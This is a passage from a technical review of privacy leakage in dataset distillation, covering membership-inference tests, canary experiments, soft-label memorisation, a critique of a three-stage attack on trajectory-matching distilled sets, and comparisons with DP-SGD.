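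When Carlini, Feldman and Nasr also tested the random subset on all of CIFAR-10, the attack's advantage fell to 1.6%. An attack can recognise the images that the network trained on, but the network never trained on 99% of the private records, so it cannot reveal them. Dong and colleagues had measured an advantage of 1.06% for distribution matching, with an uncertainty of 1.20 points, so their experiment gives no evidence that distillation is more private than the random subset. Like the imaginary hospital's release of 250 scans, the random subset looks private by this measure but exposes every record in it.

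The reply puts the highest possible advantage of an attack on a 1% subset at 2%. Direct counting gives 1%, as it did for the hospital, because the subset holds 250 of about 25,000 private records. A ceiling of 2% would be right for 500 images, and Dong and colleagues in one place treat the 1% setting as 50 images for each of the ten classes. The measured 1.6% is above the 1% ceiling, but chance alone typically shifts an advantage by almost half a point over 50,000 guesses, so the conclusion is the same with either ceiling.

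Carlini, Feldman and Nasr also say that distribution matching from real images leaks about as much as the subset when the candidates are the chosen records. The published figures vary more than that, with distillation leaking much less than the subset on CIFAR-10 and CelebA and much more on FashionMNIST. Distillation seems to partly disguise its starting images on some datasets, but an attacker's advantage of 47% or 64% is far too high to call the result private.

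### The assumptions in the proof

Their next objection is that the simplified method in the proof does almost nothing. If the synthetic images start as a random sample of real images, their mean is already nearly that of the full class, so $\bar x - \bar s^{\,0}$ is close to zero and each image stays almost identical to the record it started from. If they start as noise, they end as noise centred on the real mean. Beyond the starting images, the method uses only the mean of the private data, so it is no surprise that it reveals little about records outside the starting set.

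The reply's claim that the shift cannot noticeably improve on the starting images is slightly too strong, because each class moves to its own mean, which carries some information. In their appendix, Dong and colleagues report that networks trained on noise shifted in this way reached about 27% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr give 59% for distribution matching as used in practice, so the proof doesn't cover the method that makes useful distilled sets.

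A more serious objection is that the assumed distribution of trained models already gives differential privacy without distillation. Drawing an output with a probability that falls exponentially with its loss is a standard way to achieve differential privacy, known as the exponential mechanism. It guarantees an ε of twice the range of the loss. If the loss on one example always lies between 0 and 1, ε is at most 2, even for a network trained directly on the original records. Under the conditions that Dong and colleagues set, the loss can differ by at most $2LB$ between two images, so direct training already gives ε ≤ $4LB$. Distillation only multiplies this bound by $m/n$.

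The proof therefore assumes that training is private and then shows that averaging makes it more private. Ordinary training with gradient descent is random, but nobody has shown that it follows the distribution the proof assumes. If it did, and if the loss had a modest range, membership inference would fail against ordinary networks, but the LiRA attack succeeds against them. Dong and colleagues took the assumption from a 2019 paper by Sablayrolles and colleagues, who used it to design attacks. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr call that earlier use harmless because it involves no privacy guarantee.

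### Why an attack cannot give an upper bound

No attack on a method with true ε can have a ratio of TPR to FPR above $e^{\varepsilon}$, leaving aside the small failure probability δ. An attack that reaches a ratio of ten therefore proves that ε is at least 2.30, but a better attack might show that it is higher. The ε guaranteed for a private generator is an upper bound on the leakage of any record under any attack, whereas an empirical ε is a lower bound, so the two are not directly comparable.

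The value of 2.30 isn't a reliable lower bound on ε either, because Dong and colleagues took it from one point on the attack curve and gave no margin of error. Suppose an attack on equal numbers of members and non-members flags ten members and one non-member. The ratio is ten and its natural logarithm is 2.30, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for the logarithm runs from about 0.35 to 6. Earlier work that used attacks to estimate ε reported the lower end of such an interval. It also chose records and datasets that were as exposed as possible, while Dong and colleagues averaged over the whole dataset, where a few exposed people barely affect the result.

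### A class with one or two images

To show how much an average can hide, Carlini, Feldman and Nasr built a deliberately bad case:

1. They made a dataset $D$ from CIFAR-10 by removing every image of class zero (aeroplanes) except one.
2. They made a second dataset $D'$ in the same way but kept two images of that class, so that $D$ and $D'$ differ by exactly one record.
3. They distilled each dataset with distribution matching, starting from noise and using the same number of synthetic images for both, and trained many networks on the results.
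4. An attacker then queried each network on the extra image and had to say whether the network came from $D$ or $D'$.

The attacker was right every time. In $D$, the synthetic images of class zero get all their information about real aeroplanes from one photograph. In $D'$, they also contain information about the extra image, which passes into the trained network. The extra record has a weight of one half within its class, while the averaging argument relies on a weight of one in several thousand. With 50 synthetic images for the class, $m/n$ would be 25, and a bound of that order is too large to limit the leak.

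The setup otherwise matched the one in which Dong and colleagues had found no leakage, with images that started from noise and an attacker that used only the trained network. If distribution matching really had an ε of 2.30, no attack could tell $D$ from $D'$ with an advantage above about 82%.

A training set with only one aeroplane is unrealistic, and the test doesn't show that a typical CIFAR-10 record leaks. But differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, so one failure refutes a general guarantee. Small classes also occur in practice. A hospital that distils scans by diagnosis may have only two patients with a rare disease, and a leak may harm them most.

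### The comparison with DP-SGD

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr also question whether the privacy is free. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD, the standard way to train a network with differential privacy, which caps each record's influence on every training step and adds noise. The networks had the same design as those of Dong and colleagues. They also included two published results for an ε of 2, one by Tramèr and Boneh from 2020 and one by De and colleagues from 2022. Delta was $10^{-5}$.

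| Method | Test accuracy | ε | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching, 1% distilled set | 59% | none | 1.06 ± 1.2% |
| DP-SGD, same network | 61% | 8 | 2.8 ± 0.8% |
| DP-SGD, same network, very little noise | 77% | above 5,000 | 3.0 ± 1.0% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 64% | 2 | "<0.8%" |
| De and colleagues | 66% | 2 | "<0.8%" |

The accuracy figures are the strongest part of the comparison. Private training did slightly better than distillation at ε = 8 and was five to seven points ahead at ε = 2. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr also compare distillation's 59% accuracy with the 96% of the best networks, and treat the 37-point gap as the accuracy lost in exchange for whatever privacy distillation offers. Much of the gap comes from the small network, because three-layer networks of this kind reach only about 85% even with all 50,000 records. The remaining loss is about 26 points.

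The column of attack advantages is weaker evidence. An ε of 2 proves only that the advantage is at most about 76%, not that it is below 0.8%, so the table may contain a fraction printed as a percentage. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.9%, so the guarantee excludes almost nothing and the low advantage of 2.8% is purely a measurement.

With the two doubtful entries set aside, distillation has the lowest measured advantage in the table, but its difference from DP-SGD is within the margin of error. The two are effectively tied on this measure, which does not support the reply's claim that distillation is "strictly dominated" by DP-SGD on every dimension. The row with an ε above 5,000 has a meaningless guarantee and still shows an advantage of only 3%. An average over all of CIFAR-10 cannot distinguish a well-protected model from an unprotected one in this setting, which weakens the evidence for both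 distillation and DP-SGD.

DP-SGD gives a data holder one private model to share, whereas Dong and colleagues wanted a private training set from which the recipient could train any network. The comparison shows that distillation is a poor way to get a private classifier, but a data holder who has to release a dataset would need a distillation method with its own privacy guarantee.

### The claim since 2022

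Dong and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer. They have not revised their preprint since 1 June 2022, and the website of Sony AI, where Dong did the work as an intern, still says that distillation provides "privacy for free". Some later work treats their claim as settled. In *Connect the dots*, Odoh (2024) says that Dong and colleagues "proved the link" between distillation and differential privacy, and tries to find the ε that distillation provides.

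Two later papers are more careful. *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation* (2025), a theoretical paper, warns against confusing resistance to membership attacks with a formal guarantee, and says it does not claim that distillation is provably private by itself. *SoK* (2025), a review of data minimisation in machine learning, grants that distillation exposes less data to whoever receives the result, but adds that there is no formal protection against inference from the synthetic examples unless the method includes an explicit privacy constraint.

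Papers on new distillation methods still list privacy as a benefit. In their 2026 paper on difficulty-guided sampling, Li and colleagues say that distillation mitigates privacy problems because later training no longer uses the original dataset directly. Whoever trains on the distilled set does indeed never receive the raw records, but this doesn't establish how much of those records the synthetic images contain.

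Zou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Distillation Based on Saliency-Driven Prototype Alignment*, list privacy-preserving learning among the applications of distillation. They say that the older technique of selecting real images offers limited privacy because it has to use real data. Their own method encodes the real images, clusters the codes within each class and uses the cluster averages to guide a diffusion model. This averaging protects a record only if its cluster is large.

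Other 2026 papers make a weaker claim. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Private Face Recognition Training Dataset Publication via Identity-Decoupled and Geometry-Preserving Face Distillation*, cite Dong and colleagues for the view that distilled images "may provide implicit privacy effects". They call this only a by-product and add a separate step to make it harder to link a synthetic face to a real person. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026), which presents attacks on distilled sets, accepts that traditional distillation may help privacy but finds that newer methods leak. It suggests the cause may be trajectory matching, in which networks first overfit the real records and distillation then stores the path of their weights in the synthetic images.

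## How real records end up in a distilled set

Private information gets into a distilled set mainly in two ways. The images may start as real records and change very little, or a network that has memorised some records may shape the images or their labels. Zhao and Zhang presented the fullest measurements of both at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Their canary test, in which the attacker queries only the final network, did not detect a further leak that is plainly visible in the images.

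### Starting from real records

In Zhao and Zhang's canary test, each of the 32 private datasets contained the same 49,500 ordinary CIFAR-10 images and about half of the 500 mislabelled canaries. They distilled each dataset to 1,000 images per class, trained a network on each distilled set and attacked the network with LiRA. Each canary was missing from 16 datasets, which gives 8,000 pairs of a canary and a dataset without it, so an FPR of 0.1% allows eight false alarms.

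Zhao and Zhang used a small three-layer network for the distillation because the optimisation did not converge with ResNet-18, the larger network that they trained afterwards. They started the distilled images from three sources: 1,000 randomly chosen private records per class, random pixels, and outside images from CINIC-10. CINIC-10 extends CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, and they took only images that CIFAR-10 does not contain.

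| Method | Starting images | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | Private records | 84.33% | 18.02% |
| Distribution matching | Noise | 72.52% | 0.24% |
| Distribution matching | Outside images | 75.00% | 0.18% |
| Improved gradient matching | Private records | 84.43% | 17.74% |
| MTT | Private records | 81.81% | 1.51% |
| MTT | Outside images | 80.42% | 0.18% |
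| DATM | Private records | 84.54% | 1.29% |

The table leaves out the other combinations, whose accuracy Zhao and Zhang considered too low to be useful.

When distillation started from private images, distribution matching and gradient matching each exposed about 18% of the canaries. When distribution matching started from noise, the attack found 0.24%, or about 19 of the 8,000 cases in which a canary was present. When it started from outside images, the attack found 0.18%, or about 14. Guessing would find eight. The two rates are too close to show which source is safer. Starting from outside images lowered accuracy by about nine points, and starting from noise lowered it by about twelve.

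Zhao and Zhang then separated the canaries that had served as starting images from the rest. Each class has almost 5,000 records and needs 1,000 starting images, so about a fifth of the canaries should end up among them. If $s$ is the share of starting canaries that the attack finds and $o$ is the share of the others, the overall rate should be

$$\text{TPR} \approx 0.2\,s + 0.8\,o.$$

| Method | Starting canaries found ($s$) | Other canaries found ($o$) | Overall rate from the formula | Measured overall rate |
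|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 88.89% | 0.16% | 17.9% | 18.02% |
| Improved gradient matching | 88.70% | 0.09% | 17.8% | 17.74% |
| MTT | 7.02% | 0.11% | 1.5% | 1.51% |
| DATM | 36.05% | 0.24% | 7.4% | 1.29% |

The formula fits three of the four methods. For distribution matching, one fifth of the canaries served as starting images, and the attack finds 89% of them, which accounts for almost all of the 18% average. It finds the other canaries about as often as guessing would, so a record's exposure depends on whether it was randomly drawn as a starting image.

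DATM doesn't fit. Its overall rate of 1.29% means that only about 3% of the canaries can have been starting images. The likely reason is that DATM starts only from records that an expert network already classifies correctly, a rule Guo and colleagues adopted to avoid wrong initial soft labels. A cat with the false label "truck" passes this filter only if the expert classifies it as a truck, and few canaries do so before the expert has memorised them.

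DATM's low overall rate therefore comes more from filtering canaries out than from disguising them. The attack found 36% of the canaries that got through, five times the rate for MTT. That figure is based on roughly 235 cases, compared with about 1,600 for the other methods. Because the test used mislabelled canaries, it did not examine the ordinary, correctly labelled records that DATM prefers.

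Other selection rules have the opposite effect. Zhao and Zhang tested a coreset method that keeps the records a network learns and then forgets most often during training. Mislabelled images, such as the canaries, are often among them. With room for 20,000 records, the method kept 74% of the canaries, while a random choice kept about 40%. The attack then found 72.94% of the canaries. Some ordinary records that had been safe in a network trained on the full dataset also became much easier to identify once they were in the coreset, probably because each record has more influence on the network when the training set is smaller.

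### Why the starting images survive

Guo and colleagues published pictures of distilled images from sets of different sizes. With very few images per class, the distilled images keep almost nothing of their starting images except colour and a vague shape, because the easy patterns that suit a small set change them heavily. With 1,000 per class, they change little, because the hard patterns that suit a large set alter only a few details. As a result, distilling 1,000 images per class took Guo and colleagues only 1.05 times as much computation as distilling 50.

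Large distilled sets also train more accurate networks, so a data holder who wants accuracy ends up with images close to the records. It isn't clear that optimising the images helps much at this size. Guo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 10,000 random real CIFAR-10 images and got 84.6% accuracy with one type of normalisation layer and 87.2% with another. Zhao and Zhang's distribution matching, which started from private records, gave 84.33%. The two groups trained their networks differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that this distilled set was no more useful than the raw records it started from.

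Records outside the starting set leaked almost nothing, and Zhao and Zhang give a separate reason for each method. Distribution matching uses untrained networks, which have memorised no records, and the canaries make up at most 1% of the data, so they barely move the average features. Gradient matching trains its networks for only a few steps. MTT and DATM match stretches of the expert networks' training from the first 40 to 60 passes through the data, and those networks memorise mislabelled images only slowly.

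These explanations depend on the settings. One record has little weight among 5,000, but when Carlini, Feldman and Nasr tested a class with only one or two images, a single record was enough for a perfect attack. Matching later parts of an expert's training could also pass on what the expert has memorised by then. DATM matched later parts than MTT, and its rate for the other canaries was the highest of the four at 0.24%. That is about 19 cases, compared with eight expected from guessing, so the evidence is weak.

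### Copies that the membership test misses

When MTT started from private records, it scored only 1.51% on the membership test. But Zhao and Zhang compared its distilled images with the photographs they started from and found a clear resemblance, so anyone with the distilled set could recognise the originals.

They suggest that the score is low because the network memorises the distilled version of a canary together with its false label. When the attacker submits the original photograph, the network treats it like any new picture and tends to predict the true class. Its confidence in the false label therefore hardly rises, and LiRA relies on that rise.

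Networks often train on flipped and slightly shifted copies of images, so LiRA can query the model on flipped and shifted copies too. Zhao and Zhang suggest that trajectory matching acts as an unusual extra alteration that the attacker cannot easily imitate. They call this a potential explanation and did not test it by, for example, querying the network with the distilled images.

Someone who receives the distilled set can see the resemblance to real images without querying a network. The paper's main text says that MTT "entirely compromises" privacy through this resemblance. The appendix says, more cautiously, that visual similarity points to a risk but should not decide whether privacy has leaked. Zhao and Zhang show examples of copying but do not count how many starting images remain recognisable. For a face or a medical scan, one recognisable example would be enough to harm the person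 in it.

Starting distillation from images outside the private dataset seems to avoid this problem. Zhao and Zhang took a selection of distilled images and searched the private dataset for the three closest matches to each, using a copy detector that represents every image as 512 numbers. None of the matches clearly resembled the distilled image, whether it was made with distribution matching or MTT. MTT needed 20,000 optimisation steps when it started from outside images, compared with 1,500 from private ones. Distilled images that look different from the private ones can still carry private information. Some attacks, such as those in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, try to rebuild records from information that no single distilled image shows.

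### What a trained network passes on

Many distillation methods rely on a network, often called a teacher, that was trained on the private records. Examples include the expert networks in MTT and the networks that generate soft labels. If a teacher has memorised a record, its outputs can pass information about that record into the distilled set.

Zhao and Zhang measured this in a related technique, data-free knowledge distillation. A teacher network trains on the private records. A generator then learns to produce images that match the statistics stored in the teacher's layers. A student network learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs on those images. Although the student never receives a private image, it reached 92.09% accuracy, and the attack found 43.38% of the canaries in the teacher's training data.

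The synthetic images looked nothing like the canaries. One pair had a structural similarity of 0.17, where identical images score 1, but the teacher's logits (raw class scores) for the two images had a correlation of almost 0.999. By copying the teacher's response to the synthetic image, the student also learned part of the teacher's response to the canary.

Checking only the student's predicted labels would have missed this. The teacher gave every canary its false label, while the student did so for only 5.28%. In most cases the student scored the true class highest but still scored the false label higher than it would have without the canary, and LiRA detects that difference. In 2023, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues had already used membership attacks to show that distilling a teacher into a student gives the teacher's training records only limited privacy.

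SRe2L, the staged method for ImageNet, also takes its images and labels from a trained network. Zhao and Zhang did not test it, but it could similarly pass on what that network memorized.

Diffusion methods can leak through the starting image or through the model. Zhao and Zhang trained a public diffusion model further on the private images and then replaced each record with a generated one. When they gave the model both a text prompt and the original record, networks trained on the output exposed 12.65% of the canaries. With text prompts alone, the attack did no better than guessing. Earlier training on a huge public collection probably made the model less likely to memorise a few mislabelled pictures. Zhao and Zhang leave open what would happen with a diffusion model trained only on private data.

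*Classifier-Derived Guidance for Diffusion-Based Medical Dataset Distillation*, a 2026 paper on sharing scans, trains both its models on the source images without differential privacy. It lists memorised scans and membership disclosure as risks that still need testing.

### Soft labels and memorised facts

Soft labels give the teacher a direct channel. The teacher turns its logits $z$ into probabilities with

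$$\hat y_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes. A low temperature gives nearly all the probability to one class, much like a hard label. A moderately high one reveals how the teacher ranks the others.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether a teacher's soft labels for some records can reveal what it has memorised about others. They trained a student on some of the teacher's training records, with the teacher's soft labels, and tested it on the rest. In the cleanest experiments the true labels were random, so the student could not infer them from patterns in the data.

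In an invented example, a teacher scores each record as twice its first feature minus its second, and calls the record positive if the score is above zero. Record A, with features (1, 0), scores 2, and record B, with features (1, 1), scores 1. With hard labels, the student learns only that both are positive. At a temperature of 1, the soft labels are 88% and 73%, which convert back into scores of 2 and 1. The student can then solve for both of the teacher's weights and work out that the teacher gives record C, with features (0, 1), a score of −1 and calls it negative. The student could not have determined C's label from the hard labels for A and B.

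A student needs about $d$ records to recover a linear teacher with $d$ weights. The teacher can memorise random two-class labels for up to about $2d$ records, so there is a range of training-set sizes in which it memorises every label and the student can recover them. Behrens and Zdeborová used a teacher with 1,600 weights and about 2,000 training records. A student trained on four fifths of those records correctly labelled at least 99% of the rest.

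Networks with a hidden layer also recovered all the held-out labels in some settings. Behrens and Zdeborová then trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, as a teacher on 30% of all sums of two numbers modulo 113. They stopped training when the teacher had memorised its sums but not yet learned the rule for addition. At a temperature of 10, students given enough of these sums answered all the rest correctly. On sums the teacher had never trained on, the students did no better than the teacher.

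Another experiment used GPT-2, an early language model. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with a random label from 1,000 possibilities. Guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time.

| Share of the teacher's records given to the student | Correct labels on the remaining records |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

The leak depends on the small probabilities in the soft labels. At a temperature of 0.1, which makes soft labels almost hard, the results in the addition experiment no longer depended on the teacher. Setting the smallest probabilities in each label to zero also reduced what students recovered. Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that keeping only the largest few probabilities may stop students from learning memorised information, but they did not test this as a privacy defence.

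These results show that the channel exists, but not how much an ordinary distilled set leaks through it. The students received real, unaltered inputs, and in the GPT-2 experiment they received at least a fifth of the teacher's records. A distilled set of 100 images contains far fewer labels. The attacker would also need to already have the inputs of the other records, such as a person's scan, and would learn only the labels the teacher had memorised for them. Zhao and Zhang's test of DATM, which uses soft labels, found little leakage from canaries outside the starting set, perhaps because DATM's experts had not yet memorised them.

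Soft labels are sometimes safer than hard ones. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* compared distilled students with ordinary fine-tuned models in three families of language models, and found that distillation cut memorisation of the training data by more than half. Students trained on hard outputs inherited 2.7 times as many examples specific to the teacher as students trained on soft ones. The teachers had learned from ordinary text, where general patterns help a student far more than they do with random labels.

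### Student, fraud and patient records

Tables of personal data raise the same problem, but copies are harder to see. In *Causal-Privacy Audit Workflow for Synthetic and Distilled Data in Dropout Support*, Zheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied 4,424 records of university students, with details such as age, course, parents' education, debts and whether the student dropped out. They made several kinds of artificial data from 3,539 of the records and held back the other 885. One was a distilled set of 1,000 points, made with a version of KIP. A model trained on the distilled set ranked students by dropout risk almost as well as one trained on the real records (AUC 0.802 versus 0.819).

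Zheng, Zhuang and colleagues measured how close each artificial point lay to its nearest training record and its nearest held-back record. The distilled points showed the strongest tendency to lie closer to the training records, ahead of points from two ordinary generators and from one with a stated differential privacy budget. The usual checks had not revealed this. The audit found no sign of wholesale copying, and a membership test based on average distances found no general sign of leakage.

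The raw comparison is biased because there were four times as many training records as held-back ones. Even without a leak, the real student nearest to almost any point would usually be a training record. Comparing the distilled set with the other artificial data is more informative, since the same imbalance affects all of them. The distilled points may also have started from real students' records. The paper describes the starting points only as balanced between the two outcomes.

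Zheng, Zhuang and colleagues say the closeness does not prove membership disclosure. They recommend keeping the distilled set for controlled internal work and not releasing it widely without further safeguards. A student with a rare combination of age, course and debt could be recognisable from a point close but not identical to their record.

A membership test can also be run on the wrong model. *Secure and Explainable Fraud Detection in Finance via Hierarchical Multi-source Dataset Distillation* (2025) reports an attack AUC of 0.502, almost exactly what guessing gives, as part of its case for "strong privacy protection". But the attack targeted a model trained on all the real records, so the result shows that this attack was weak against that model and doesn't measure leakage from the distilled data.

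In *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models*, Thakur, Molaei and colleagues (2026) distilled patient tables with differential privacy, which adds noise during distillation, mostly at an ε of about 2 to 3. A membership attack based on distances performed near chance, even though the attacker had the real dataset as well as the distilled one. That result is an average, so the formal privacy limit matters more for an unusual patient. In one of their datasets, only 98 people in the training data had developed myeloma, a blood cancer, so averaging over thousands of records could not protect them, yet the largest distilled set held 1,000 synthetic myeloma cases.

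### Comparison with DP-SGD

Zhao and Zhang also trained networks with DP-SGD and compared them on the same canary test with one version of each other technique, not always the version that leaked least. The coreset method in the table keeps often-forgotten records, but random selection leaked less. The diffusion model in the table was given the original records, but using text prompts alone leaked less. Training time is relative to ordinary training.

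| Method | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 100.00% | 1.0× |
| Coreset selection | 92.57% | 72.94% | 2.9× |
| Data-free knowledge distillation | 92.09% | 43.38% | 2.9× |
| Diffusion model | 82.64% | 12.65% | 385.4× |
| MTT from outside images | 80.42% | 0.18% | 39.7× |
| DP-SGD, 4 passes through the data | 83.26% | 0.40% | 0.4× |
| DP-SGD, 16 passes through the data | 90.36% | 9.31% | 1.9× |

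Zhao and Zhang conclude that DP-SGD offers the best balance of privacy, accuracy and efficiency. The table supports this for most versions shown, but MTT from outside images leaked less than either DP-SGD network. The attack found about 14 canary cases out of 8,000 for MTT and 32 for the shorter DP-SGD run. But MTT was almost three points less accurate and took about a hundred times as long. Zhao and Zhang did not report a DP-SGD network tuned to match MTT's accuracy, which might have leaked as little.

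MTT from outside images has no formal guarantee. The DP-SGD networks have one, but their ε values are about 44 million and 180 million, and even an ε of 8 rules out almost no attack. To keep accuracy high, Zhao and Zhang set the noise at only 0.6% of the cap on each record's contribution. The two DP-SGD runs differ only in length, so the longer training raised TPR from 0.40% to 9.31%. Aerni and colleagues, whose approach Zhao and Zhang followed, defend such baselines by arguing that the competing defences offer no guarantee either.

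MTT also had 10,000 labelled public photographs of the same ten classes, which DP-SGD did not. Zhao and Zhang's tables have no row for a network trained on those photographs alone, so it isn't clear how much of the 80.42% came from the private records. A hospital studying a rare disease may have no comparable public images to start from.

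## What can be reconstructed from a distilled set

A membership attack starts with a record that the attacker already has. In reconstruction, the attacker starts without the record and tries to work out what it contains. Researchers use the word for three different results:

| What the attacker gets | How to check it | Where researchers have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| A typical image of a class | A classifier puts the image in the right class | Attacks on distilled sets of CIFAR-10 |
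| A likeness of one record | The image is much closer to that record than to similar images from outside the dataset | Distilled images that started from private records |
| The record itself | The image differs from the record only by slight noise | Attacks on the weights of wide networks trained on a few hundred images |

A typical image of a frog shows only what frogs look like, which harms nobody. In face recognition, however, each class is usually one person, so a typical image is a likeness of that person, and an attacker can do harm without recovering the exact pixels. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026), which derives limits on reconstruction, treats a recognisable face as the natural privacy harm for the celebrity photographs in CelebA.

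The likenesses in the table are copies that distillation barely altered, and anyone can see them without an attack. A 2026 paper claims that attackers can also recover private records from the distilled set as a whole.

### An attack on trajectory matching

In *Turning Black Box into White Box*, Huajie Chen and colleagues argue that publishing a set distilled by trajectory matching also exposes the owner's network. Because the method matches weights, anyone who trains a network of the same design on the distilled set should end up with similar weights. They can then read the output of every layer as well as the predictions.

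The attack has three stages:

1. **Architecture inference.** The attacker distils similar data with every combination of five trajectory-matching methods and four network designs, then trains networks on the results. A classifier learns to recognise each combination from the way the training loss falls.
2. **Membership inference.** The attacker trains a local network on the published distilled set and passes images through it. A second network learns to label each image "member" or "non-member" from the outputs of all the layers.
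3. **Model inversion.** This means searching for inputs that a trained network assigns to a chosen class, in the hope that they resemble its training data. The attacker trains a diffusion model on similar images and rewards it for pictures that the local network assigns to the requested class.

On CIFAR-10, the first stage identified the right combination in 79% to 82% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing. The table shows the later stages for distilled sets made with ResNet-18. SelMatch is a trajectory-matching method that starts from selected real records and updates only some of them. Inversion success is the share of generated images that a classifier trained on the real data assigns to the requested class.

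| Method | IPC | Accuracy of local network | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Inversion success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTT | 100 | 54.6% | 3.2% | 0.77 |
| MTT | 1,000 | 64.3% | 19.9% | 0.89 |
| SelMatch | 100 | 78.2% | 45.7% | 0.94 |
| SelMatch | 1,000 | 83.2% | 74.8% | 0.95 |
| DATM | 100 | 76.4% | 76.0% | 0.94 |
| DATM | 1,000 | 82.5% | 72.7% | 0.94 |

Attack success mostly rises with the local network's accuracy, and Huajie Chen and colleagues conclude that better distilled sets leak more. But the membership figures are surprisingly high. LiRA identified only 8.4% of members at the same FPR in networks trained directly on CIFAR-10 records. The reported share for the new attack on DATM is about nine times as high, although the local network never saw the records. LiRA uses only predictions, so the comparison is not exact, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

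### Which images counted as members

The choice of test images may explain this. Huajie Chen and colleagues randomly split the training images, distilled 80% of them, and put the other 20% into the attacker's own collection "as the member samples". For CIFAR-10, the rest of that collection came from CINIC-10.

Taken literally, this means the attack model learned to label 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as members even though they played no part in the distillation, and presumably to label the CINIC-10 images as non-members. The local network had no connection to either group, so the attack model could only learn how CIFAR-10 images differ from CINIC-10 images. It would then also label the distilled records as members, because they are CIFAR-10 images too, and score well without detecting membership.

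CINIC-10 combines all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs. In *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) warn that the two sources may have different distributions. CINIC-10's colours are similar to CIFAR-10's but not identical, and its pictures are noisier, not always centred, and less typical of their class. Its deer class, for example, includes cows and goats.

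If the non-members came from CINIC-10, they were probably only its ImageNet pictures, which would be the easiest to tell apart from CIFAR-10. CINIC-10's training set also contains 20,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and about 16,000 of those would have been among the distilled records. If these had stayed in the non-member group, the same photographs would have counted as both members and non-members, and an attack could hardly have found over 70% of members while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members.

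"Member samples" could also be a mistake for "non-member samples". Unused CIFAR-10 images would be a fair comparison group, and the result would then show a serious leak. But the attacker would also need some known members to train the attack model, and Huajie Chen and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to the real dataset.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, propose checking for this problem with an attack that never uses the model. If it beats guessing, the members and non-members must differ in some way unrelated to training. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies a variant to models for tabular data. It keeps the test datasets and their membership labels but uses a model trained on entirely different data. Only success beyond that baseline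 counts as leakage. The equivalent test for a distilled set would repeat the attack with a local network trained on a set distilled from other images. Huajie Chen and colleagues cite the work on blind baselines but report no such test.

Their test without the hidden layers doesn't settle the question either. For SelMatch at 100 images per class, the TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 53.1% to 3.3% when the attack model was given only the network's final output. It fell from 9.7% to 0.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 9.1% to 0.1%, the same as guessing, on Tiny ImageNet. Huajie Chen and colleagues see this as proof of how much a local copy helps. But hidden layers also keep details of texture and framing that could reveal which collection a picture came from, while the final layer mostly reflects its class.

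The 53.1% figure is uncertain. The main results give 45.7% for the setting named in that test, with ResNet-18, and about 53% for a set distilled with a small convolutional network. The test may have used the latter set.

### Did the attacker copy the owner's network?

Other results cast doubt on the idea that the local network is a near-copy of the owner's. The local network was always a ResNet-18, whatever design the owner had used. At 1,000 images per class, the attack on DATM reached a TPR of 77.6% when the owner had used the small convolutional network and 72.7% when the owner had used ResNet-18. A ResNet-18 cannot have the same weights as the small convolutional network, so the attack didn't need to copy the owner's weights to succeed.

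Huajie Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem about two networks that start from identical weights and train on almost identical datasets. If no image differs by more than $\delta$, the weights after $t$ steps differ by at most

$$\big[(1 + \eta\sqrt{m}\,C)^t - 1\big]\,\delta,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is the number of weights and $C$ depends on how smoothly the network's output changes. This helps to explain why similar distilled sets give similar loss curves, which is what the architecture stage relies on. But it doesn't compare a network trained on a distilled set with one trained on the records.

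The limit also grows too quickly to be useful. ResNet-18 has 11.2 million weights. With a learning rate of 0.01 and $C = 1$, the factor in brackets is about 34 per step, so after ten steps the limit is more than $10^{15}$ times $\delta$.

### Why the canary test found so much less

The canary test by Zhao and Zhang also used DATM at 1,000 images per class and a ResNet-18, but found only 1.29% of the canaries. Differences between the tests explain part of the gap, since DATM filters out most mislabelled starting images and LiRA uses only the network's final output. When it did not use hidden layers, the newer attack also found only 3.3% of members, although with a different method and a smaller set.

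Ordinary records can serve as starting images, and those may well leak. With 80% of CIFAR-10, each class has 4,000 records, so a set with 1,000 images per class starts from a quarter of them. An attack that recognised every starting record and no others would have a TPR of 25%, well below 72.7%. At 100 images per class, the starting records are only 2.5% of the total, but the reported TPR was 76.0%. Nearly all the members found would have to be outside the starting set, where Zhao and Zhang found only 0.24% of canaries. A difference between the two image collections would explain the high rates more easily than a leak that large.

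### What the inversion stage recovered

In the inversion stage, the diffusion model learned from the attacker's image collection, with two extra terms in its loss. One rewards images that the local network puts in the requested class. The other is meant to make the images reproduce the trajectory of the local network's weights as it trained on the distilled set. With SelMatch on CIFAR-10, success was 0.94 with both terms, 0.91 with only the class term, 0.68 with only the trajectory term, and 0.47 with neither.

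The trajectory term, as printed, is

$$L_{\text{traj}} = \frac{\|\eta\,\nabla L(c, h(\hat x; \tau_i))\|^2}{\|\tau_{i+1} - \tau_i\|^2},$$

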